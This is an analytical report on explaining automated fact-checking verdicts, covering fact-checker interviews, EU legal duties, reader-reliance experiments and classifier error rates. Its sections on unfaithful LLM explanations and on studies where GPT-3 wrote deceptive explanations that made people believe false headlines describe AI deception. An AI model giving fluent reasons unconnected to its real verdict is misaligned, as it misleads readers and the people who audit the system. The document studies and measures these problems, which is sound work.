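For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists about the explanations they need. Three were from Poland, and the others worked in Argentina, India, Ireland, Nigeria, Ukraine, the United States and Zimbabwe. The interviews took place in June and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers asked participants to go through a claim they had recently checked, and to say which automated tools they used and how they thought those tools worked.

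Ten people is a small sample, and all the interviews were in English. The researchers had trouble recruiting more people, partly because several large elections were under way. They report hearing no new themes after the eighth interview. People may also describe their own work as more orderly than it is.

The interviews covered four stages of fact-checking, and participants needed different information at each one.

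| Stage | What the tools do | What fact-checkers want to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding claims | Monitor social media, filter and rank claims | Keywords, and the features that made a claim stand out |
| Finding evidence | Search for documents, locate images, detect bots | Search terms, sources checked, why each source is relevant and credible |
| Reaching a verdict | Detect manipulated media or misinformation | Evidence used, reasoning, causes of uncertainty |
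| Publishing | Edit, summarise and draft text | How to repeat the check, with detail suited to the verdict and context |

Most participants didn't much care how a tool found claims, because a missed claim does little harm and other tools might catch it. The Nigerian journalist had worked out that one tool for live debates tended to pick out words such as "highest" and sentences containing figures. This rough theory was enough for him to use the tool.

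The fact-checkers wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the person who first made the claim, and avoided news reports that only cite another source. Automated systems mostly use Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks, so a fact-checker might be unable to use a system's evidence even when its verdict is right.

Participants also expected to open every source and confirm that it supported what the program had written. This seems wise, since Warren and colleagues cite an earlier test in which journalists found that only 58% of the evidence sentences a tool retrieved were relevant to the claim. When fact-checkers have no more documents to consult, they contact officials or academics, so a program that can't reach a verdict would help them most by identifying the missing information.

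Numerical confidence scores were often unhelpful. One Polish participant asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said that a score of 70% without explanation would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as the key report coming from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted.

Participants wanted the program's process explained in terms of their own work. An American journalist recalled a tool that came with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow. She would rather be told that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords. Seven of the ten also wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data, so they could judge where it was likely to fail. The Nigerian journalist, for example, had found that most AI tools didn't understand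 African accents.

Participants most wanted readers to be able to repeat a fact-check. One Polish fact-checker's organisation avoids paid detection tools for this reason. Another organisation puts a short list of arguments at the top of each article. If the arguments don't lead to the verdict, the team goes back to work on the article.

Participants disagreed about faithfulness. Three would accept a simple explanation they could pass on to readers, even if the tool worked differently inside. The American journalist worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

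Fact-checkers' articles aren't faithful records of their research. One participant called the research chaotic, yet he writes the article as a series of logical steps. This is acceptable because readers can follow the steps and check the conclusion themselves. But they can't learn from the article how accurate the fact-checker will be on the next claim, and people who rely on a program without checking its work need to know how accurate it will be.

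### The eight properties proposed in 2020

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, proposed eight properties of a good explanation. They took seven from Sokol and Flach's general list for machine learning and added impartiality, based on research about journalism. They then checked ten explainable systems for these properties, counting one as present if the system's design addressed it at all.

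| Property | Meaning in fact-checking | Systems out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actionable | Corrects the claim, or identifies its false part or credible sources against it | 0 |
| Causal | Uses a full causal model of how inputs lead to the verdict | 0 |
| Coherent | Agrees with natural laws and, ideally, with what the user already knows | 3 |
| Context-full | Appears with the claim and whatever else is needed to understand it | 10 |
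| Interactive | Lets users give the system feedback | 2 |
| Impartial | Keeps partisan language and opinion from influencing the explanation | 2 |
| Parsimonious | Contains the necessary information with little redundancy | 7 |
| Chronological | Takes account of when the claim was made and what was known then | 0 |

The ten systems did best on the properties that are easiest to achieve. Highlighted words are brief and appear in the context of the article, so "video", "featured" and "image" would count as both context-full and parsimonious. None of the eight properties requires an explanation to cite evidence that a person can open, and none explicitly requires faithfulness, though the causal property comes close.

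Coherence is the most doubtful of the eight properties. A reader who believes that vaccine production kills sharks may find a correct explanation incoherent because it contradicts that belief. Kotonya and Toni recognise that coherence is subjective and settle for agreement with natural laws. They then say that systems based on attention or generated text lack coherence because they are "non-deterministic". But a trained network normally computes the same attention weights for the same text, and a rule that always gives the same result can still be wrong.

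Kotonya and Toni also identified two gaps that matter more in practice. When a claim is unverifiable, the explanation should identify the missing evidence. In addition, all ten systems explained only the final verdict, although an earlier step, such as the choice of documents, may have caused a mistake.

Warren and colleagues object that the 2020 list reflects what developers expect to be useful and was not derived from users' needs. Their interviews give limited support to several of its properties, including coherence and impartiality. They would qualify parsimony, because fact-checkers wanted specific explanations but needed enough detail to repeat the work. They add that explanations should be replicable and verifiable, and should cover uncertainty and gaps in the information.

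They also question the single-word verdict. Some organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain, publish a verdict of one or more sentences, which can separate the true parts of a claim from the false ones. One participant liked this format but warned that a loaded verb could introduce the writer's slant.

### A testable list

The interviews, the 2020 survey and the needs of the publisher suggest six requirements. Each one comes with a test that somebody could run.

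| Requirement | Who needs it most | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The disputed claim | Publisher | Two people who read the explanation mark the same sentence in the article |
| The evidence, with its date and exact location | Fact-checker | A person opens the source and finds the passage |
| The inference from evidence to verdict | Reader | People who receive the evidence without the verdict reach the same verdict |
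| The search, including terms, sources and time | Fact-checker | Another person repeats the search and finds the same key documents |
| The uncertainty and its cause | Reader | The explanation identifies a weak source or a gap, and verdicts with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time |
| The evidence that would change the verdict | Publisher and developer | A tester supplies such evidence and the verdict changes |

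The volunteers in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition performed a task similar to the inference test, and they rarely agreed with the systems when the evidence conflicted. In such cases, an explanation probably needs more than a list of sources, because people have to know how the program weighed them.

The last test also checks faithfulness. Let $v(c,E)$ be the program's verdict on claim $c$ given documents $E$, let $R$ be the documents that the explanation cites, and let $D$ be new evidence of the kind that it identifies as decisive. If the explanation is faithful, then normally

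$$v(c,\,E \cup D) \neq v(c,\,E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(c,\,E \setminus R) \neq v(c,\,E)$$

The second condition can fail even when the explanation isn't at fault, because $E$ may contain other documents that support the same verdict. A tester should remove those as well. If the verdict stays the same with no relevant evidence left, the cited documents can't have been necessary for it.

The six requirements don't guarantee a correct verdict. They make it possible for somebody else to find out whether the verdict is correct.

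### Two explanations of the same wrong verdict

Suppose the library story reports that the council voted on Tuesday 12 May to close the main library, which is true. Two programs label the story false. The content-only classifier gives it a probability of 0.80 and highlights "video", "featured" and "image". The evidence-based program produces this:

> The claim that the council voted on 12 May to close the main library is rated false, with moderate confidence. Item 6 of the council's minutes for 14 April records a 7–4 vote to keep the library open. A search of the council's website for "main library" at 9 a.m. on 13 May found no later vote, but the minutes for 12 May were not yet online. A record of a 12 May vote to close the library would change the verdict.

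The highlights don't identify a disputed claim, and they involve no search or outside evidence. They account for the score, but accounting for a score isn't the same as inferring that the claim is false. The 0.80 might be well calibrated across a test collection, but it has no cause that anyone could investigate.

The classifier's output can also be changed, but only by a trivial edit. Replacing "video" with "footage" would be enough to get the story passed, which is why the last requirement in the list is for evidence. Publishers of false stories could make the same edit.

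The second explanation formally meets all six requirements, but the verdict is still wrong. The publisher can see the mistake immediately, because a vote in April doesn't rule out a different vote in May. They can also send in a recording of the meeting, the kind of evidence that should change the verdict. A fact-checker could phone the council's clerk. The developer learns that the program treats an old decision as proof that nothing has changed, and that it should have answered "not enough evidence".

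A reader could also notice the gap in the dates, but many would probably see the words "council's minutes" and check no further. An explanation that makes a mistake easy to find can also make that mistake more convincing to readers who don't check.

### Fluent explanations that are not faithful

Language models can now write explanations like the second one in seconds, but a convincing explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

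A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, based on the prompt and what it has already written. If it gives the verdict first, it then writes reasons that fit the verdict, but those reasons need not match the computation that produced it. The model may have answered "false" because similar claims in its training data were false, and then cited the council's minutes because fact-checks usually cite documents.

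Asking a model for its reasons before its verdict is better, because the verdict can then depend on them. It may not, though, because the model also has the claim itself and may have learned about the event in training, so it can reach the same verdict whatever the reasons are. Training a model on people's preferences could make this problem worse if people reward explanations for sounding convincing.

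Deng and colleagues tested whether models' verdicts depended on the sentences they cited by deleting those sentences. One model kept most of its accuracy, so most of its verdicts didn't need the cited sentences, even if a reader would have found that they supported the verdict. Other models did much better on this test, so developers can reduce the problem.

Lu and Setiawan's test with hidden names suggests that some of these verdicts may come from memorized information. A model that has memorized facts about an event could cite documents for a verdict it reached without them.

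The models in both studies are small or somewhat dated, and newer models may cite their evidence more faithfully. But newer models also write better, and a well-written explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Developers would have to repeat the deletion tests on each new model.

In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, fixed rules sometimes overrode the language model's verdict. When this happens, an explanation that shows the model's reasoning next to the final verdict leaves out the rule that decided it. A faithful explanation has to cover the whole system, including its rules and its search, as Kotonya and Toni requested in 2020.

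An explanation can also mislead when every citation is accurate. Suppose a program finds four documents that support a claim and two that contradict it, then cites only the two that contradict it. A reader who opens both will find what the explanation describes. Only a record of the search would reveal the other four, which is a good reason to include one even for readers who will never repeat the search.

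If the cited evidence settles the claim, faithfulness may not matter to the publisher or the reader of that one story. When the minutes record the vote, it doesn't matter to them how the program came to cite the minutes. The developer still needs to know, and so does a platform that will apply thousands of later verdicts without checking them.

Expressing uncertainty is difficult for similar reasons. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that phrases such as "I'm not sure" can make people rely less on a language model, which helps when the model is wrong. They also cite findings that models tend to be overconfident, so these phrases need the same calibration test as a percentage.

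A publisher can check a citation, but usually only somebody with access to a platform's system can delete documents from it and run it again. In *Governing Algorithmic Truth*, Shin evaluates audits, procedures for contesting verdicts and independent oversight bodies as ways to govern automated fact-checking. Audits seem the most suitable of these for testing faithfulness.

### What platforms must explain under EU law

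Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out the main duty to explain a moderation decision. If a hosting service, such as a social media platform, removes, hides or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the user who posted it a "statement of reasons". False news is often legal, so platforms will usually rely on their terms.

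The statement must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances that the platform relied on
- any use of automated tools to detect the post or reach the decision
- the law or term that the post broke, and an explanation of why it did so
- the user's options for challenging the decision

It must also be as precise and specific as the circumstances reasonably allow and give the user a realistic chance to use those options. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, notes that platforms must also submit their statements to an EU transparency database.

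Suppose the platform tells the library story's publisher only that an automated system classified the post as false news, which its terms prohibit. The platform could argue that the classification is the fact it relied on. Article 17 is probably better read as requiring more, because a publisher can't effectively challenge the classification without knowing which statement is supposed to be false. But the article doesn't explicitly require the platform to name that statement or cite a document that contradicts it.

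The duty also has gaps. The statement goes to the user who posted the content, so a publisher whose article somebody else shared may never receive it. Article 17 gives readers no right to a statement. The duty applies less clearly to a warning label that leaves the post as visible as before than to removal or demotion. Article 17 wouldn't normally apply to a browser extension that rates news for its user, because the extension doesn't host the articles.

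Article 20 gives users of online platforms a way to complain, though most small companies are exempt. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. It must also send the user a reasoned decision and information about other options, including out-of-court settlement. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

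This may not amount to a right to have a person review every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) accepts that such a right could seem the most natural interpretation, but argues that the word "supervision" leaves room for staff to oversee the process at a higher level without examining each complaint. The text also gives some support to the stronger reading, because the ban on purely automated means applies to the decisions themselves. The difference matters a great deal for a false positive, because if a second program rejects the library publisher's complaint and staff monitor only that program's error rate, a person might never look at the council's minutes.

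### Whether data protection law and the AI Act add anything

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where a law authorises them or where the person gives explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

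These rights belong to people whose personal data the system processes, so a newspaper company can't use them on its own behalf. A freelance journalist whose account a program suspends might be able to use them if losing the account seriously affects their work. Hiding a single post would rarely be significant enough. If a moderator makes a real decision after seeing the classifier's output, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

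The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right under the EU's AI Act to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, credit and policing. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

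News classification isn't on the list of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list is exhaustive and that a system's intended purpose determines whether an entry covers it. The closest entry is point 8(b), for systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote.

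Under the draft guidelines, point 8(b) covers a classifier only if its provider intended it to affect elections. The actual effect is irrelevant, so a classifier isn't covered merely because it wrongly hides a true story about a candidate the day before the vote, though this may well affect the election. The guidelines add that media outlets will often fall outside point 8(b), unless, for example, they belong to a campaign organisation. Point 8(b) would be much more likely to cover a "fake news" filter that a party bought to hide unfavourable coverage from voters.

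The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives political ad targeting and chatbots that promote a candidate as examples of systems that are covered, and neutral chatbots with information about voting as an example of systems that are not. Neither set of examples includes news classifiers or fact-checking tools. An ordinary classifier that a platform runs all year therefore seems to fall outside Article 86, although the guidelines are only a draft.

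The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives as the AI Act's general starting date. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the rules that classify them, until 2 December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

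Even where Article 86 applies, any equivalent right elsewhere in EU law takes precedence. AlgoSoc interprets this to include the right to an explanation under Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(1) of the GDPR. For most decisions about news, the Digital Services Act is therefore the main source of a right to an explanation.

### The legal minimum and the list

Article 17 covers part of the testable list. The table compares them.

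| Requirement | What Article 17 guarantees |
| --- | --- |
| The disputed claim | Nothing explicit, though the platform must explain why the post broke its terms |
| The evidence | The facts relied on, with no explicit duty to cite documents |
| The inference | An explanation of why the term applies |
| The search | Only whether the platform used automated tools |
| The uncertainty and its cause | Nothing |
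| The evidence that would change the verdict | Nothing, but the user learns how to complain |

The explanation a platform must give depends heavily on the wording of its terms. If they prohibit "false statements about public events", the platform has to explain why the library story is false, which is hard to do without naming a claim and some evidence. If they prohibit "content that our systems rate as low quality", a low rating is enough to break the rule, and the platform can explain its decision without discussing the library. A platform could therefore avoid much of the burden by drafting vaguer terms.

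Article 17 lets a user challenge a restriction, while the list also serves readers, fact-checkers and developers. A platform may have good reasons to give some users less than the full list, since a detailed account of its signals could help spammers avoid them. That concern applies far more to highlights such as "video" than to evidence. A publisher who learns that the council's minutes contradict their story can't remove the contradiction by rewording the story, but if the story is true, they can produce better evidence.

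## Whether explanations help people judge news

Suppose readers see the true library story labeled false, with an explanation underneath. Some of them will reject the label if the explanation makes the mistake easy to notice, but more of them will accept it if the explanation only sounds convincing. Researchers have tested this in online experiments, usually by showing people a mix of true and false items with an automated system's verdicts.

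Trusting a system more is different from relying on it appropriately. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with a verdict, and it is appropriate when they accept the correct verdicts and reject the wrong ones. Let $c$ be the share of verdicts that are correct, $a_r$ the share of correct verdicts that readers accept, and $a_w$ the share of wrong verdicts they accept. If readers have to answer "true" or "false", their accuracy is

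$$A = c\,a_r + (1-c)(1-a_w)$$

An explanation that raises the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect verdicts by the same amount $d$ changes readers' accuracy by $(2c-1)d$, where $c$ is the share of the system's verdicts that are correct. This change is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time. Readers can therefore become more accurate by deferring more often to a system that is usually right, without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

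### Keyword highlights and warning labels

In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a detector that got every fourth story wrong. They recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 201. Each participant worked through a queue of stories, half of them fake, until they had picked 12 to share as true. One group had no help, and another could see the detector's verdict and confidence. Three more groups could also see explanations: a heatmap of important keywords, charts of how much weight the detector gave each related article and source, or both.

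Without help, 68.4% of the stories people shared were true. With the detector and all its explanations, 75.1% were true, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.050). The explanations did not significantly improve on the detector's verdict alone. Someone who shared only the stories the detector labeled true would also have reached about 75%.

People who saw only the keyword heatmap agreed with the detector on 51% of the stories they shared or reported, compared with about 70% in the other groups. They also gave the detector the lowest estimated accuracy, 46% on average. Mohseni and colleagues take this as a sign that the heatmap prevented overtrust, because people noticed that the detector was relying on keywords.

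That seems to describe correctly what people noticed, but it doesn't show that they relied on the detector more appropriately. The detector was 75% accurate in every group, so the heatmap group's estimate of its accuracy was the furthest off. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether people rejected the detector's mistakes or its correct verdicts. It counts only verdicts that people opened, and the heatmap group opened fewer than the group with all the explanations.

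In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) studied warning labels on social media posts. They asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each of 20 posts. One group saw no labels, another saw a warning on every false post, and a third saw the warning with a description of how ordinary users and an AI system had produced it.

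Without labels, people's willingness to share was 0.27 points higher for true posts than for false ones. The warning widened this gap by 0.135 points, and the warning with an explanation widened it by 0.217. Both increases were significant, but the difference between them was not, so the evidence that the explanation added anything is weak. Because the labels were always correct, every increase in acceptance counted as an improvement, and the experiment did not measure what the same explanation would do for a wrong label.

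### When a language model gives the reasons

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, separated ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones. They had 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements about Wikipedia articles. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten retrieved passages and wrote a short paragraph with a verdict and reasons. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

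People were 59% accurate with the claim alone, 73% with the ten passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The advantage of explanations is less clear when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right. The last two columns of the table show the results of the formula above for a more reliable and a less reliable system, assuming that readers would behave the same way.

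| What readers received | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | Expected accuracy, system right 95% of the time | Expected accuracy, system right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 60% | 56% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 78% | 69% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 84% | 66% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 85% | 69% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 72% | 66% |

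When ChatGPT was wrong, readers who saw its explanation accepted its answer 65% of the time. Their accuracy was 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Out of 100 typical claims, ChatGPT would judge about 78 correctly and about 22 incorrectly. People who read its explanations would judge about 20 more of the 78 correctly than people who saw only the claim, but 3 fewer of the 22. At these rates, people judge more accurately with explanations than with no help if the system is right more than 35% of the time, and more accurately than by reading the passages if it is right more than about 70% of the time.

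These thresholds are rough because the groups were small and readers might trust a system less if it often failed. The claims were also obscure, so people gave up little knowledge of their own by relying on the system. But accepting every verdict would have given 78% accuracy, higher than the 74% people reached by reading the explanations and deciding for themselves, and this comparison requires no assumptions.

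Some readers caught the mistakes, and in about 41% of those cases they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said a claim about the death and burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have fewer chances to use the cue that helped them most.

Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides of a claim reduced overreliance, but readers then had to work out which side was right. Joe Torre ranks fifth in baseball for wins as a manager, but when asked to support the false claim that he ranks third, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph that simply repeated the wrong ranking.

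### AI fact-checks on political headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used actual news and a much larger sample. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked them either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would share it. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could choose to open ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that a person believes, or would share, minus the percentage of false ones.

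ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change discernment. Among people who had to see them, discernment for belief fell by 4.5 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines.

The average combines larger effects, some harmful and some helpful. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the true headlines, it labelled three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four mislabelled true headlines fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. But people became 11 points more willing to share the true headlines it had labelled correctly.

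*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses these data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% by counting every "unsure" as a mistake. Such low accuracy would explain why ChatGPT didn't help. However, its answers were more informative than this figure suggests, because 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. A reader who believed every headline except the ones ChatGPT called false would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. The participants couldn't have known this, since nobody had told them that the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were usually true.

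People who chose to open ChatGPT's fact-checks believed more false headlines than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled the headlines false. The two groups may have differed from the start, so this doesn't show that opening the fact-checks caused the belief.

### Reasons for a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict could mislead people through its label, the reasons given for it, or both. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separated these effects. In it, 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then received feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. About half the feedback was wrong. Some participants received only the label "true" or "false", and the rest also received reasons written by GPT-3.

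One false headline said Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called it true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons for the label raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. Explaining a wrong verdict on a true story, like the one about the library, would therefore make readers believe it even less.

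Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because an honest explanation often supports what the reader already thinks, which leaves less to change. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reasons given would not have supported the verdict even if true. A tendency to stop and think, measured with a short test, gave no significant protection against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

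The researchers selected GPT-3's best explanations, so the results apply most directly to deliberate deception. A system's ordinary mistakes may come with weaker reasons.

### Newer experiments

Explanations of a claim's wording were surprisingly helpful in one recent study. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explain whether a claim's language suggested that it was true or false. Other explanations covered the speaker, including their job, party and record of accuracy. In the first experiment, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy was 57.7% without explanations, 73.1% with explanations of the wording and 70.6% with explanations about the speaker. It was 85.1% when both explanations suggested the same answer.

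This does not necessarily show that explanations based on wording are useful, because people can gain just by following an explanation that happens to point to the right answer. The researchers drew the test claims from a wider pool, where GPT-4o's verdict was right for only 44% of the claims with matching explanations. Readers would be unlikely to reach 85% by following such explanations, so the test claims were probably not typical of the pool.

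In the second experiment, 158 people saw the two explanations one after the other, and another 73 saw none. When the explanations disagreed, accuracy was between 22% and 35%, compared with 48% to 56% for people who saw none. One participant judged a claim true from personal knowledge, but then lost some confidence because the AI system had described the claim's language as emotionally charged.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's prediction, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the prediction, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

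People used 73% of the correct predictions and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 39.5% of the wrong predictions when given reasons for the verdict, 32.1% when given reasons for the uncertainty and 35.5% when given no explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference. However, people read less when given explanations. In the two groups with explanations, 55% to 57% of people opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without.

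*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested a live chatbot that people could question as much as they liked. Unlike DeVerna and colleagues, the researchers found that the chatbot helped people judge headlines, but its wrong verdicts still swayed them.

Any benefit may last only while people have the help. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they discussed news headlines and images with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Accuracy rose by 21% during the conversations, though the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong. When participants judged new items without the chatbot straight after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so boredom could explain some of the decline, and accuracy before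 each conversation did not change significantly. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people learned nothing lasting than that the chatbot harmed their judgement.

### How the studies measure trust and reliance

| Study | Trust or attitude | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Estimate of the detector's accuracy | Agreement with verdicts that people opened |
| Epstein and colleagues | Six questions on the system's ability, benevolence and integrity | Willingness to share labelled and unlabelled posts |
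| Si and colleagues | Confidence in one's own answer | Accuracy when the system was right and when it was wrong |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Attitudes to AI in general | Belief and sharing for each type of verdict |
| Danry and colleagues | Six questions, as in Epstein's study | Change in belief after right and wrong feedback |
| Gong and colleagues | Ratings of usefulness and understanding | Accuracy with matching and conflicting explanations |
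| Warren and colleagues | Questionnaire about trust in the system | Use of correct and wrong predictions |

People's trust and ratings don't always reflect whether an explanation helps them. In Epstein's experiment, the explanation did not increase trust in the labels, but people who saw it were at least as good at choosing what to share. In Gong's first experiment, people rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either explanation alone, but were less accurate with them. A developer who reports only that users liked an explanation, or that it increased their trust, has not shown that it helped them judge news.

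Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the system less used the documents more. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also used the predictions more (a correlation of 0.43), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. These figures are hard to reconcile because the groups did not differ much in trust or in use of the predictions.

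### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Si and colleagues compared a verdict with reasons to no verdict, so the gain they found includes the value of the verdict itself. The Danry and Warren studies compared verdicts with and without reasons, which is a better test of the explanation. When the verdict was wrong, adding reasons made Danry's participants do worse but made little difference to Warren's. A likely cause is that Warren's participants could check the reasons against the documents.

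The answers participants can choose from also matter. Si's participants had to say "true" or "false" and accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, while Warren's could ask for more research and accepted 36%. Half the predictions in Warren's study were wrong, and the instructions encouraged people to consider whether the system was good enough to use, so they were probably more careful than someone scrolling through a news feed.

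DeVerna's null result and the finding that the live chatbot helped may both be correct. The 2026 researchers suggest three reasons for the difference. Their chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and people could ask it questions instead of looking at screenshots. An explanation's form may also matter, because a fluent paragraph can hide a poor method that a heatmap highlighting odd keywords could expose.

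### Whether an explanation can make up for unreliability

None of these experiments shows that a written explanation of a single verdict makes readers accept fewer wrong verdicts without also making them reject too many right ones. They therefore don't support accepting an unreliable classifier, as some people would, on the grounds that readers can use its explanations to overrule its mistakes. Danry's explanations made wrong verdicts more persuasive, and Warren's had no clear effect. Si's readers resisted mistakes better when they saw explanations for and against, but they were 14 points less accurate when a single explanation would have been right.

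There is still a good case for explanations from a system that is usually right. Few people will spend two and a half minutes reading passages about every claim, and readers in Si's study did much better with an explanation than with nothing. But most of that benefit depends on the system being right, so it shrinks as the system becomes less reliable, which is when explanations are supposed to help.

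The gains and losses also occur on different stories. A platform could point to the 20 extra correct judgements in every 100, but the library's publisher would be among those whose stories readers judged less accurately. Average accuracy over all verdicts can rise even while readers accept more of the wrong ones, so a developer who wants to rely on explanations as a safeguard should test them on verdicts known to be wrong, and compare them with a bare label and with the source documents.

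## Ethical objections to using classifiers on news

Readers often accept a classifier's wrong verdicts, even when they see an explanation. A platform that uses a classifier on news is therefore itself responsible for the classifier's mistakes. How serious these mistakes are depends on how many there are, whose articles they affect and what happens to an article after the classifier flags it.

### How many true articles a classifier would hide

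Suppose a platform runs a classifier on one million articles, 10,000 (1%) of them fake, and hides everything it flags. In the ordinary test of the ISOT audit, Verma's linear classifier caught 3,536 of 3,580 fake articles (98.77%) and wrongly flagged 24 of 4,186 real ones (0.573%). At those rates, the platform would hide 10,000 × 0.9877 = 9,877 fake articles and 990,000 × 24/4,186 = about 5,676 real ones. Only about 64% of the hidden articles would be fake (9,877 / (9,877 + 5,676)).

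The same classifier did worse on new topics, with a recall of 95.0% and a precision of 70.1% in a test where 11.9% of the articles were fake. Out of every 1,000 articles, 119 were fake, and the classifier flagged 113 of them. At that precision, it also flagged about 48 of the 881 real ones, a false positive rate of about 5.5%. The table applies these rates to the million articles and adds the transformer DistilBERT, which flagged about 77% of the real articles on new topics.

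| Error rates from | Fake articles hidden | Real articles hidden | Flags that are correct | Real articles hidden per fake one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, ordinary test | 9,877 | 5,676 | 64% | 0.6 |
| Linear classifier, new topics | 9,498 | about 54,150 | 15% | 5.7 |
| DistilBERT, new topics | 9,992 | about 764,000 | 1.3% | 76 |

In the second row, the classifier is still right about 94.5% of all the articles, which would look respectable in a press release.

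These counts assume that ISOT's labels are correct. Some of its "fake" articles are probably true stories from unreliable websites, so more true stories would be hidden than the table shows.

The 1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If $\pi$ is the share of articles that are fake, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

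If the platform ran the classifier only on posts that users had reported, and 20% of those were fake, the new-topic rates would give a precision of 81%. If 1% of the articles it checked were fake, a classifier with 95% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%, or one real article in roughly 940, for 90% of its flags to be correct.

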